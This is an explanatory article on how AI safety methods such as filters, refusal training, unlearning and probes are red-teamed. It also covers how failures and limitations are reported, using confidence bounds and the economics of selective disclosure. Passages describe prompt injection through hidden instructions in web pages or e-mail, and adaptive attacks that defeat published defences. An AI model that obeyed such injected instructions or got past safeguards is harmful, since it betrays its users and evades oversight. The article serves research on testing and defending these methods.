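# Reporting where AI safety methods fail: red-teaming, selective disclosure and withheld results

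## Safety methods, failure cases and red-teaming

An AI safety method is a technique for making an AI system less harmful, or for detecting when it is harmful. Researchers who publish one normally report tests in which it works, then add a few sentences about where it might not. Failure reporting covers what those sentences are based on: which failures the researchers looked for, which they found, and which of those they chose to publish. Anyone who wants to use the method needs this information, because the successes alone give little idea of where the method stops working.

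The methods themselves vary a lot. Four examples:

- Refusal training is a *training procedure*. Developers train a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to recognise malicious requests and turn them down.
- An *output filter* leaves the model as it is. A second program reads each answer before the user sees it and blocks the ones that contain, say, instructions for a weapon.
- An *unlearning method* tries to take knowledge back out of a model. Researchers might train it further until it can no longer answer questions about growing dangerous viruses, while the rest of its biology stays intact.
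- A probe is an *interpretability tool*, i.e. a tool for working out what goes on inside a model. It is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity and estimates from it whether, for example, an answer is deceptive.

A *failure case* is a specific, recorded input or condition under which a safety method does not work as claimed. For the filter, that could be an answer containing weapon instructions that got through. For the probe, it could be a deceptive answer with a low score or an honest answer with a high one. A *limitation* is a looser term for any restriction that researchers state on their result, such as "We only tested in English", even if nobody has seen the method fail.

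### Not tested, failed, nothing found

One paragraph of a paper can contain three different statements in the same modest tone: "we did not test this", "we tested this and it failed", and "we searched for failures and found none".

"We did not test this" doesn't show whether the method would work under the untested condition. Readers need to know whether that condition falls within the claim. Testing a filter only in English leaves an enormous gap if the filter is offered for use worldwide, but hardly any if it is offered for English only. Readers also need to know why the test wasn't done. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of several defences stacked on one model, reports this well. It requires every figure to come from an adversary who knows the defence, and it names the one defence that could not be tested that way within the study's budget. Readers can therefore see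 which test is missing and that it was left out because of the budget, not because someone judged it unnecessary.

"We tested this and it failed" is much more useful, but a single reported failure is hard to interpret because it might be the only failure in ten thousand attempts or the mildest of four thousand failures. Readers need to know the number of cases and the rule the researchers used to pick their example. If the researchers then repaired the method, readers also need to know whether they searched for new failures afterwards or only retested the cases the repair was meant to fix.

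A report that testers searched for failures and found none is only as informative as the search. Readers need to know who searched, for how long, with how many attempts, and what they knew about the method. They also need to know whether the search could have found a failure at all. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in its 2025 write-up of a workshop on AI testing that tests of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the same model. If testers can't get a harmful answer out of the unguarded version either, their lack of success against the guarded one is no evidence that the guardrails work.

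### Where red-teaming comes from

In red-teaming, people or programs look for failures by trying to cause them. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s.

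The military meaning of red teaming later expanded well beyond playing the enemy. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by a Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon, also counts devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams. According to the task force, organisations set up all of these teams to challenge their own plans, programmes and assumptions.

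Red-teaming in computer security dates back at least to the early 1970s, before the 1980s US National Security Agency work with which Majumdar and colleagues begin their account. The US Air Force wanted one computer that could hold material at several levels of secrecy and serve users with different clearances at the same time. Honeywell's Multics operating system was a candidate, so two Air Force officers led an attempt to break into it. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) reported holes in the hardware, software and operating procedures. They also wrote that a "tiger team" of expert testers can show that vulnerabilities exist, but cannot prove that there are none. CSET made the same point about language models half a century later, and added that people still take "we red-teamed it" as an assurance of safety.

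In computer security, "red team" now has a fairly settled meaning. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation in order to improve its defences. In AI the meaning is much less settled. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) applies the name to expert testing, crowdsourced testing and automated testing, in which one model generates the attacks on another. It also notes that two developers using the same technique may carry it out quite differently. So a reader learns very little from the bare statement that a team red-teamed something.

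### What red-teaming is not

A fixed benchmark is a list of test cases written in advance. Everyone runs the same list, so scores are comparable and easy to reproduce. Red-teamers may start with such a list, but they go on to choose each new test based on the result of the last one. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, treats red-teaming as a complement to conventional evaluation. That seems right, because the two methods are used to answer different questions.

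Problems start when people treat a safety test as answering a broader question than it does, as happened with defences against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) will read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark for earlier defences measured resistance to a known set of attacks, but people read the score as resistance to attackers in general.

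The boundary moves over time. Anthropic describes a process in which experts first probe a model ad hoc, then standardise what worked, and then have a language model write hundreds or thousands of variations to create an automated evaluation. This is a sensible way to keep the findings, but the resulting test set is a benchmark again, so it covers only known failures and close variants of them.

Capability tests measure what a model *can* do, often with as much help as possible, while safeguard tests check whether a safeguard holds. CSET found that people use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. This can lead readers to credit a safeguard when the model gave no dangerous answers only because it was too weak to produce any.

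### Threat models, failure rates and adaptive tests

Whether something counts as a failure depends on what a paper claims. A *threat model* makes the claim precise by stating who might cause a failure, and with what access, knowledge and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) covers image classifiers and similar systems, where an adversary makes small changes to an input to force a wrong output. It divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Critics must also keep to the threat model when they judge whether a defence has failed. If a paper claims resistance to changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance, an attack that is small on some other measure is useful research, but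 it doesn't break the defence, because the paper didn't claim to stop it.

Karger and Schell concluded that, because of its security holes, Multics could not serve an open community of users with mixed clearances. They also concluded that it could handle Secret and Top Secret material together in what they called a benign environment, with restricted access. They reached different conclusions about the same flaws only because they assumed different things about the people at the terminals.

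Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model should assume an adversary who knows the complete inner workings of the defence. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, which allows only small, replaceable secrets, such as an encryption key. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue for realism about who the attackers are, what they want, what computing power they have, and whether they can keep querying the model. They point out that an attacker on a hosted product gets a limited number of tries before the operator notices. An attacker who holds a copy of the model's weights can usually retrain it as well, so a test that grants the weights but forbids retraining underestimates the attacker. The two positions are largely compatible, because an operator has real control over access and number of attempts but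 very little over what people find out. It makes sense to assume that the adversary knows a lot, and to be realistic about their goals, resources and access.

A *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by all cases tried, under a stated condition. (Papers on attacks usually call it the attack success rate.) The choice of what to count as a case can change it greatly. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and each attempt has a 1% chance of working. The failure rate is about 1% if each attempt is a case, but about 63% if each request is a case and counts as a failure when any of its 100 attempts works. The second figure assumes that the attempts are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Both figures are correct, so readers can't interpret either one without knowing what was counted.

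An *adaptive test* is one designed with knowledge of the method under test, which can come from reading how the method works or from watching how it responds. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive testing the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence, because researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may well stop them by accident.

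*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests seven defences against the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, and then against automated procedures that observe each outcome and revise the attack. For each defence, it uses the most successful attack of either kind. Defences with low failure rates on the fixed attacks had failure rates of up to 50.0% on the adaptive ones. The paper proposes a rival defence, which is some reason for caution about this result, and 50.0% is the highest figure, not a typical one, but the gap is still large. The gap doesn't mean that the original developers misreported anything. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* retests published defences with an attack aimed at the quantity each one computes, and presents the results as the outcome of a harder test, not as a correction of the earlier papers.

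### Testing a model and testing a claim

Most writing on AI red-teaming is about red-teaming a *model*, where testers try to get the model to do something its developer doesn't want, and each success is a bad output. Red-teaming a *safety method* instead tests the researchers' claim that the method works, and a success is any case within the threat model where that claim is false.

A model's behaviour doesn't always show whether a safety method has failed. If a model has both refusal training and an output filter, the filter might be unable to catch any harmful answers, but a red team that tests only the finished product won't notice as long as the model refuses every request. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing safeguards independently as well as together, because a strong safeguard can hide the weakness of another. Conversely, if the red team gets the model to insult somebody,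 the model has failed, but a filter whose developers claimed only that it stops weapon instructions has not. A probe fails when it gives a wrong reading, whether or not the model produces harmful output, and testers can recognise that failure only if they know independently what the right reading was.

Testing a claim is closer to what the Defense Science Board had in mind, which was challenging one's own assumptions. It is uncomfortable when researchers test their own method. Carlini and colleagues ask them to change their frame of mind completely after months of making a defence work, and to try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't. The Board warns that a red team can lose its independence by trying to work out what its sponsor really wants. This is easy to imagine when the same people are both sponsor and red team. However, they have a big advantage over outsiders because they know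 the method best.

### Worst cases and averages

An ordinary performance claim is about an average. If a translation program gets 97 sentences in 100 right, the other three are a nuisance, but the 97% figure still tells a user roughly what they want to know. A safety claim is usually that something will *not* happen, which is much harder to establish. Schroeder (1975) explained why in *Security Kernel Evaluation for Multics*. Security "places negative requirements" on a system, so its designers must block every route to an unauthorised action. A single flaw is enough to defeat them, and testing cannot demonstrate that no flaw remains.

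Random testing is particularly bad at this. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure, so this system looks the same as one that never fails. If chance picks the inputs in real use, that may be acceptable. If an adversary picks them, the adversary goes straight for the one that works. One common way to write down robustness to such an adversary is

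$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an ordinary input with correct answer *y*, *x′* is any altered version of *x* within a permitted distance ε, and *L* measures how wrong the system *f* is on *x′*. The maximum represents an adversary who picks the most damaging alteration of each input. The expectation averages over inputs, so even this standard "worst-case" number is an average of worst cases.

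A few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate the average. The maximum is usually intractable to compute exactly, so testers use the best attack they could come up with instead. The worst case a paper reports is therefore the worst that anyone found, and the true worst case is at least as bad. Schroeder's solution was to make the part of the system that had to be correct so small that an expert could verify it by reading it, but nobody can do that with a large neural network.

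Averages are still the right measure when nobody is selecting inputs against the method. If a filter blocks 5% of harmless medical questions, its users will face that rate of wrongful blocking. A bad average is also more conclusive than a good one, because a defence that fails against fixed attacks is very unlikely to do better against someone who studies it. The average success rate per attempt also matters when attempts are limited. If an operator closes an account after its third suspicious request, and the attacker can't just open another, that rate may be a better measure of the danger than the eventual success of a tester with unlimited queries.

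## What can be inferred when a paper reports few failures

Suppose a paper on an output filter reports 300 test cases and no failures. The filter may almost never fail, 300 cases may be too few to show a rare failure, or the authors may have left out other tests that went worse. Probability theory gives some idea of how much each of these could matter. For withheld results, there is also a theory that economists developed to study sellers who know more about their goods than their customers do.

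### No failures in 300 random cases

Take the most favourable assumptions first. The authors drew their cases at random from the inputs that the filter will meet in use, the cases are independent of one another, and the paper reports all of them. If the true failure rate is *r*, the filter handles one case correctly with probability 1 − *r*, and all *n* cases with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which a run with no failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

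$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a filter has no failures in n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) For 300 cases the bound is 0.99%, so the clean result doesn't rule out a filter that fails about once in every hundred cases. For 50 cases the bound is nearly 6%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million cases with no failures.

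In medicine, the shortcut 3/*n* is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a run of operations without complications that a technique is safe. They state the rule for samples of more than 30. With ten cases, the shortcut gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. If the filter had failed once in the 300 cases, the bound would rise only from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

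Using the bound as if it were an estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that haven't happened yet, warns that an upper 95% bound chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations. For example, a developer might be choosing between the new filter and an old one that failed in 800 of 100,000 cases, or 0.8%. If the developer cautiously enters the new filter's failure rate as 1%, the old one looks better. But 1% is close to the highest rate that the data allow. Someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely would now put the chance that the new filter is worse at only about 9%.

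The paper recommends starting from a prior (a probability distribution over failure rates that represents what is known before the test) based on real information. Priors meant to represent no knowledge can give different estimates. After 300 cases with no failures, a flat prior gives an average failure rate of 0.33%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that. For a new safety method, the obvious information to use is how similar methods did once more people had tested them.

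### Where the bound stops applying

These inferences depend on the cases being independent, and often they aren't. If a language model wrote the 300 cases as 30 rewordings of each of ten requests, the filter may well treat all 30 rewordings of a request alike. If it always does, the 300 cases amount to only ten tests, and the bound is 26%.

The limit on the failure rate also applies only if the filter is used in the setting where the authors tested it. Suppose they tested only in English, and 5% of the answers it will check are in other languages. The test puts no limit on the failure rate in those languages. If the filter misses everything there and 1% in English, the overall rate could be about 6% (0.95 × 1% + 5%), and testing more English cases would hardly change that.

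A deliberate search is a bigger problem because the bound covers only randomly chosen inputs, and attackers choose theirs on purpose. Once they find an input that works, they can usually send it again, so the failure rate on their inputs is close to 100% even if it is one in a million for everyone else.

The formula doesn't work for red-teaming results either. Each of a red team's attempts depends on the ones before it, so the attempts are neither independent nor a random sample. If a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, that doesn't justify putting *n* = 300 into the formula and reporting a failure rate below 1%. Estimating the failures that the search has not yet found requires methods that use the record of how the search went as well as its final result.

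### The best of ten test sets

The bound also assumes that the authors would have published the result however it came out. Suppose a method has a true failure rate of 10%, and its authors run it on ten test sets of 50 cases each. They should see about five failures per set. The chance that any particular set has no more than one is

$$0.9^{50} + 50 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{49} \approx 0.034$$

and the chance that at least one of the ten sets does so well is

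$$1-(1-0.034)^{10} \approx 0.29$$

If a method's true failure rate is 10% and the authors run ten test sets of 50 cases but publish only the best one, there is a 29% chance that readers see a failure rate of 2% or less. Calculating a confidence bound doesn't correct for this selection. The 95% upper bound for one failure in 50 cases is 9.1%, so a reader who calculates it will wrongly rule out the true rate. This mistake would happen 3.4% of the time if the authors had picked one test set in advance, which is within the 5% that a 95% bound allows for, but it happens 29% of the time when they publish the best of ten.

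*Selective reporting* means choosing which tests, results or examples to publish in a way that depends on how they came out. Authors can do this in good faith, believing that the early sets were only pilots, or that something was wrong with the set-up on the days when the method did badly. It also takes little luck to get a low failure rate this way. In about 69% of such projects, the best set will have at most two failures, which gives a published failure rate of 4% or lower.

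Reporting all ten sets takes little work compared with running the tests. Together they contain 500 cases and about 50 failures (usually between 37 and 63), which is enough to estimate the true rate quite well. Even one added sentence saying that one failure in 50 was the best of ten results would help. Readers could then allow for the selection, which raises the upper bound from 9.1% to about 14%.

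Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a seller who has *N* pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only *k* of them. In the equilibrium he describes, the seller reports the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst piece reported. The seller therefore can't fool the buyer. But this requires the buyer to know *N*, and readers of a paper on a safety method usually don't know how many results there were to choose from.

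### Why silence can be bad news

The same literature has a surprisingly optimistic result about people who withhold information they could disclose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. Customers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as they like but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, customers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", customers should conclude that there are exactly six. The seller can anticipate this, so they might as well print the true number on the box. Grossman's seller is a monopolist, so the result doesn't depend on pressure from competitors.

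Suppose a safety method's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that all authors have tested their methods and know the number. If nobody published it, readers would assume the average, 0.5, so authors with methods above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once they do, the unpublished methods average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 gains by publishing, and so on down to zero. Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom proved a general version, in which the seller discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision in every equilibrium of the kind he considers. If this held for AI safety, nobody would need rules about failure reporting, because readers could treat any missing result as a terrible one and authors would publish to avoid that.

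### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, observed that company managers are reluctant to disclose information even when doing so wouldn't change the company's future earnings. He explained this by arguing that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any information, so silence might mean bad news or no news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that assuming the worst is then inappropriate, which helps sellers who do have bad news conceal it.

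Applied to safety methods, the model still has quality uniform between 0 and 1, but only a fraction *p* of authors have tested their method. Authors who haven't tested have nothing to report and can't prove that they haven't tested. Authors who have tested publish if their result is better than what readers assume about silent authors. So tested authors stay silent below some quality *t*, and at exactly *t* they are indifferent between publishing and staying silent. In the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith states the general condition that *t* must equal the average quality of all silent authors.

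Two groups are silent. A fraction 1 − *p* of all authors never tested, and their methods have average quality 1/2. A fraction *pt* tested and got a result below *t*, and theirs average *t*/2. This gives

$$t=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac12+pt\cdot\frac t2}{(1-p)+pt}$$

and after multiplying out,

$$\frac{p\,t^2}{2}+(1-p)\,t-\frac{1-p}{2}=0$$

The solution between 0 and 1 simplifies to *t* = √(1−*p*) / (1 + √(1−*p*)).

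| Share of authors who tested (*p*) | Quality below which they stay silent (*t*) | Share of all authors who are silent | Share of the silent who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

At *p* = 1, Grossman's result holds again and everybody publishes. As *p* rises towards 1, withholding seems to disappear strikingly slowly. Even if readers are 99% sure that an author has tested, authors whose results are in the bottom 9% do better by saying nothing. At *p* = 0.5, silence does an author fairly little harm, since readers lower their estimate of the method only from 0.5 to 0.41.

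The table also gives some idea of how suspicious to be of a paper that reports no red-teaming results. In a field where red-teaming is rare, most such papers have no results to report because nobody ran the tests. If red-teaming becomes routine, the same omission is more likely to mean that results were withheld, and readers will also suspect an author who hasn't tested.

### What a verifiable statement adds

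Suppose readers get proof that a particular author red-teamed the method, but neither the proof nor the paper gives the results. At *p* = 0.5, readers had put the method at 0.41. They now lower that to 0.21, the average for methods whose authors tested them and kept quiet. Once authors expect such proof to be available, *p* is effectively 1 for them, and they no longer benefit from staying silent, because readers can't attribute the silence to a lack of testing.

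This works only if the author can't decide, after seeing the results, whether to provide the proof. An author with a quality of 0.3 would do better to be grouped with those who may not have tested, who are rated 0.41, and so would not mention the red-teaming. The proof therefore has to exist before the results do, for instance as a dated public plan, or come from somebody else, such as the outside firm that did the red-teaming.

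The model implies that a rational reader should become more suspicious on reading "we red-teamed our method" with no further detail. CSET found that people instead take this sort of sentence as an assurance of safety.

Authors who say only that *some* red-teaming took place are free to choose an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) extends Dye's model to sellers who pick their own test and reveal which one they picked only if they disclose the result. These sellers prefer tests that are more accurate and more likely to produce a result, but they also tend to choose simple pass/fail tests and set the pass mark too low. In the uniform example with *p* = 0.5, the author would set the pass mark at 0.41, so a pass could mean anything from perfect quality down to barely better than readers would assume if no result were disclosed. Readers can conclude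 only that the method's average quality is about 0.71. A minimum standard set by a regulator would make a pass more informative. In an extension where sellers already know something about their product, those with good news choose tests that are harder to pass. If something similar holds for AI safety, authors who commit to a demanding adaptive test are showing some confidence in their method before any results come in.

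So a useful statement has to identify the test and include the number of cases or attempts. A good failure report contains both anyway. The statement also has to disclose whether there were other tests. Otherwise an author could prove that one test took place, publish its good result and leave out nine others. Milgrom's main model avoids this problem by assuming that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that others study cases where nobody can check how much data the seller has.

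### If lying is possible, or telling the truth is expensive

Unravelling needs disclosures that are true, checkable and free, and Grossman acknowledged that this excludes a lot. A buyer can easily check an orange seller's claim of "ten oranges", but a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is hard to check, mostly because nobody can say what "best" means. Many claims in safety papers are closer to the doctor's. Readers can't verify "our filter is robust", but they can verify "the filter missed 12 of these 500 cases" if the authors release the cases and the filter. "We found no failures" is harder to verify because readers would have to check the search itself. A log of the attempts would help, provided it is complete.

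Cost is easier to model. Smith presents a version due to Verrecchia, in which everybody knows that the seller is informed but disclosure costs an amount *c*. A seller then discloses only if the gain is larger than *c*. With uniform quality, the threshold is *t* = 2*c*. If documenting the red-teaming costs authors the equivalent of 0.1 on the quality scale, the bottom 20% stay silent, and at a cost of 0.5 nobody publishes anything. Smith mentions a common criticism, that the cost in this model doesn't depend on how good the news is. For safety methods it probably does, because bad results, unlike good ones, may contain working attacks that are dangerous to publish. Silence is therefore a little less damning than the simple model suggests, since some authors stay silent to protect the public.

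Readers are another weak point. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in which senders could reveal or withhold what they knew. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected to get away with it, and on average they judged the receivers correctly. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety papers get little such feedback, because they rarely find out what a paper left out. Even at *p* = 1, then, some authors would probably benefit from withholding unfavourable results.

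Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, more often than these models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear being sued. The models assume that people care only about the immediate impression they make. Researchers who expect others to re-test their method have a reason to report its failures first, which the simple version of Dye's model doesn't capture.

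### Making disclosure compulsory

Requiring authors to publish all their results, so that they can't hide bad ones, could discourage them from testing in the first place. In Matthews and Postlewaite's model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), a seller who can test a product before selling it will test it and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test it if disclosure is mandatory.

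The uniform example shows why. Under voluntary disclosure, an author who doesn't test gets credit for a quality of *t*. An author who tests gets credit for the result or for *t*, whichever is higher, because they can withhold a bad result. That credit averages (1 + *t*²)/2, so the gain from testing is (1 − *t*)²/2. The gain is 0.17 when half of all authors test and 0.5 when all of them do. If testing is free, everybody tests. Readers know this, so *p* = 1, and unravelling leads authors to disclose their results without a rule requiring it.

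If disclosure is instead compulsory and authors comply, readers can infer that an author who reports no results hasn't tested, and they assign the method the average value, 0.5. An author who tests must publish the result, which is also worth 0.5 on average. The author therefore expects no gain from testing, and even a small cost or a slight dislike of risk is enough to make them prefer not to test.

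Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a less extreme conclusion by making testing costly and letting firms adjust their prices to the results. In their model, firms still have some reason to test under compulsory disclosure, but less than if they may keep silent. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of existing information, but voluntary disclosure can lead firms to produce more of it, so either rule can be better for society, depending on the model's parameters. They also assume that the state can find out, at least sometimes, whether a firm has information. If nobody could enforce the disclosure rule, Dye's model would apply again.

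How much of this applies to AI safety is debatable. Researchers test partly to impress readers, but also to repair the method and because a reviewer may reject a paper without tests. Those last two reasons would remain even if researchers had to publish every result. But while any paper needs ordinary tests, authors can often skip a determined attempt to break the method without anyone complaining. A rule requiring researchers to publish all their red-teaming could quite plausibly lead them to do less of it.

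The problem goes away if the rule also covers testing. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also require them to disclose it. In practice, regulators don't know enough to specify the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American mattress makers, who have to test their mattresses against a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A compulsory red-teaming standard for AI would have the same weakness, because it would name particular attacks and access conditions, and new attacks would appear after it was published.

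### Severe tests

An idea from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo applies to all these cases. In her 2018 book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, she argues that passing a test supports a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it had any. She calls such a test *severe*. Severity depends on both the test and the claim, so the same data can test one claim severely and another hardly at all.

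If the filter's failure rate were 1%, for example, a random test of 300 cases would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so it is a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 1%. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 26%, so the clean result only weakly supports the claim that the rate is below 0.1%. The test barely tests the claim that no well-informed attacker can get past the filter, because it would have come out clean whether or not such an attacker could.

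Selective reporting lowers the severity of a test without changing any number in the published table. If the authors fix one test set of 50 cases in advance, a method with a 10% failure rate has about a 97% chance of showing more than one failure. If they publish the best of ten such sets, that chance falls to 71%. Readers therefore need to know how the authors chose the table before judging how much it supports their claim.

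The severity of a red-teaming test depends on how likely the team was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a method does or doesn't have a serious flaw, and the red team finds nothing. If the team had a 90% chance of finding such a flaw, the reader should now put the probability of one at 9%. If the team had a 20% chance, the reader should put it at 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. Nobody knows these detection chances exactly, but authors can get some evidence about them by giving the same team a version of the method with planted flaws, without telling it about them, and reporting how many it finds. This evidence is better if the planted flaws resemble the ones an attacker would look for, though authors can't be sure that they do.

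## What researchers write about limitations

Nearly every new paper at the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP) now has a section headed "Limitations", because the organisers require one. The section was optional at two of these conferences, EMNLP and ACL, until EMNLP made it compulsory in 2022 and ACL in 2023. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, analysed 16,067 of these sections in papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers don't propose safety methods, but the sections give a good idea of which limitations researchers admit when they have to.

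### Reading 16,067 sections

The team used *coding*, a standard technique in qualitative research in which researchers attach short labels to pieces of text. They started with 18 labels for limitations and 7 for other content, such as plans for future work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, split each section into separate statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model, labelled the statements and suggested new labels where none of the existing ones fitted. The researchers reviewed these suggestions in each of four rounds and ended up with 40 labels for limitations and 10 for other content.

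To check the model, they also labelled 150 papers by hand, with at least two people per paper. Before discussion, the annotators' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.644, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. This is slightly below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Counting the model as another annotator gave 0.647, so its labels differed from people's labels about as much as people's labels differed from each other's. About 83% of the model's labels matched those the annotators settled on after discussion, and the model found about 81% of the annotators' final labels.

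The annotators also agreed much more on what counts as future work (0.82) than on what counts as a "methodological constraint" (0.34). The label for methods that performed worse than hoped has no agreement score because it was added after the first round. The percentages below are therefore approximate, and differences of a point or two mean little.

### What the requirement changed

Before conferences required a limitations section, fewer than 10% of papers had one. The share jumped to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, then rose to 98.9% at ACL 2023 and 100% at EMNLP 2025. Across all seven conferences with the rule, only 95 of 15,944 papers lacked a separate section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. The jump was so sudden that the rule very likely caused it.

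The rule's effect on what authors write is much less clear. Statements about limited scope appeared in about 30% of limitations sections in 2020 and in over 65% by 2025. Statements about constraints built into the method became less common after 2021, and scope statements overtook them at EMNLP 2022, just as the rule took effect. A cynical reading is that authors who have to admit a limitation choose the most harmless one they can think of, which is that they didn't test everything.

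The rule may have contributed to the change, but Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against concluding that it was the cause. Large language models spread through the field in the same years, and many researchers couldn't afford to test the biggest ones. Statements about the size or family of the models tested appeared in 1.3% of sections in 2020 and 17.5% in 2025.

The early figures also come from very few papers. The study's counts and percentages imply about 77 limitations sections in 2020, against almost 6,300 in 2025, so the 30% represents around two dozen papers. All were by authors who had volunteered to write a section, and people who volunteer probably have something particular to say. The share of scope statements could have doubled without any author changing their habits, because everyone else now had to write a section too.

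Limitations sections now cover more kinds of limitation in about the same space. The average number of kinds rose from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025, while the median length was 142 words at ACL 2020 and 139 at both ACL and EMNLP in 2025. The mean length at EMNLP 2025 was 176 words, or about 58 words for each kind, including any excuses and plans for future work. That is enough space to say that a method struggles with long documents, but it would be difficult to add how many documents were tested, how many the method failed on and how the example was chosen.

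### Mostly untested conditions

Over the whole period, 62.9% of the sections mention something the researchers deliberately left out of scope, such as other languages or larger models. Most of these statements amount to "we did not test this". Only 7.1% of the sections report what the team calls *empirical underperformance*, where a method did worse than a rival, a human expert or a theoretical limit, or barely improved on existing methods.

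Among ACL papers from 2021 to 2025, underperformance appears as a limitation in 7.5% of long papers and 12.2% of short ones. The difference isn't significant after correction for the 39 kinds of limitation the team compared across the formats (*p* = 0.266). If the formats didn't differ at all, there would still be roughly a 24% chance of at least one difference this striking among 39 independent comparisons. A real difference would be plausible, though, because researchers often use short papers for small experiments and negative results.

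The 7.1% only approximates the share of sections that report a failure. It includes methods that won by a small margin and misses failures that went under another label. For example, 15% of the sections have a statement about generalisation, but that label covers both methods that failed on new kinds of data and methods whose authors weren't sure how they would do. This is the most important distinction for users of a safety method. The share of sections with an observed failure could be well above 7%.

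It's also unclear whether the compulsory limitations sections led researchers to report more failures, because the team's chart of yearly trends covers only the five most common kinds of limitation, which don't include underperformance.

Papers across the field seem to report similar limitations. The team compared 29 research areas on 40 kinds of limitation, and only 32 of the 1,160 combinations differed significantly from the field average. Some of the exceptions are unsurprising, such as summarisation papers mentioning their reliance on automatic scoring about 3.3 times as often as average, and papers on ethics, bias and fairness mentioning privacy and security risks about 2.8 times as often. The test will have missed some real differences, since many of these limitations are rare and some research areas are small. Still, machine translation and interpretability papers would probably differ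 more if most authors had searched hard for the weaknesses of their own methods. Some authors may just be repeating limitations they have seen in other papers.

There is little sign here that company researchers admit less than others. Papers written entirely at large companies mention limited scope less often than papers with no large-company authors (56.6% against 63.6%), and this is the only difference between the two groups that remains statistically significant after correction. The large-company papers report underperformance slightly more often (9.0% against 6.9%), though that could easily be chance. These figures also exclude any papers that companies decided not to publish.

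### Before and after an admission

Thaeprasit and colleagues also looked at what authors place next to a limitation. Future work is a common topic in these sections, so it will often follow a limitation by chance. To find out how often, the team shuffled the statements within each paper 2,000 times and recounted what appeared next to each limitation.

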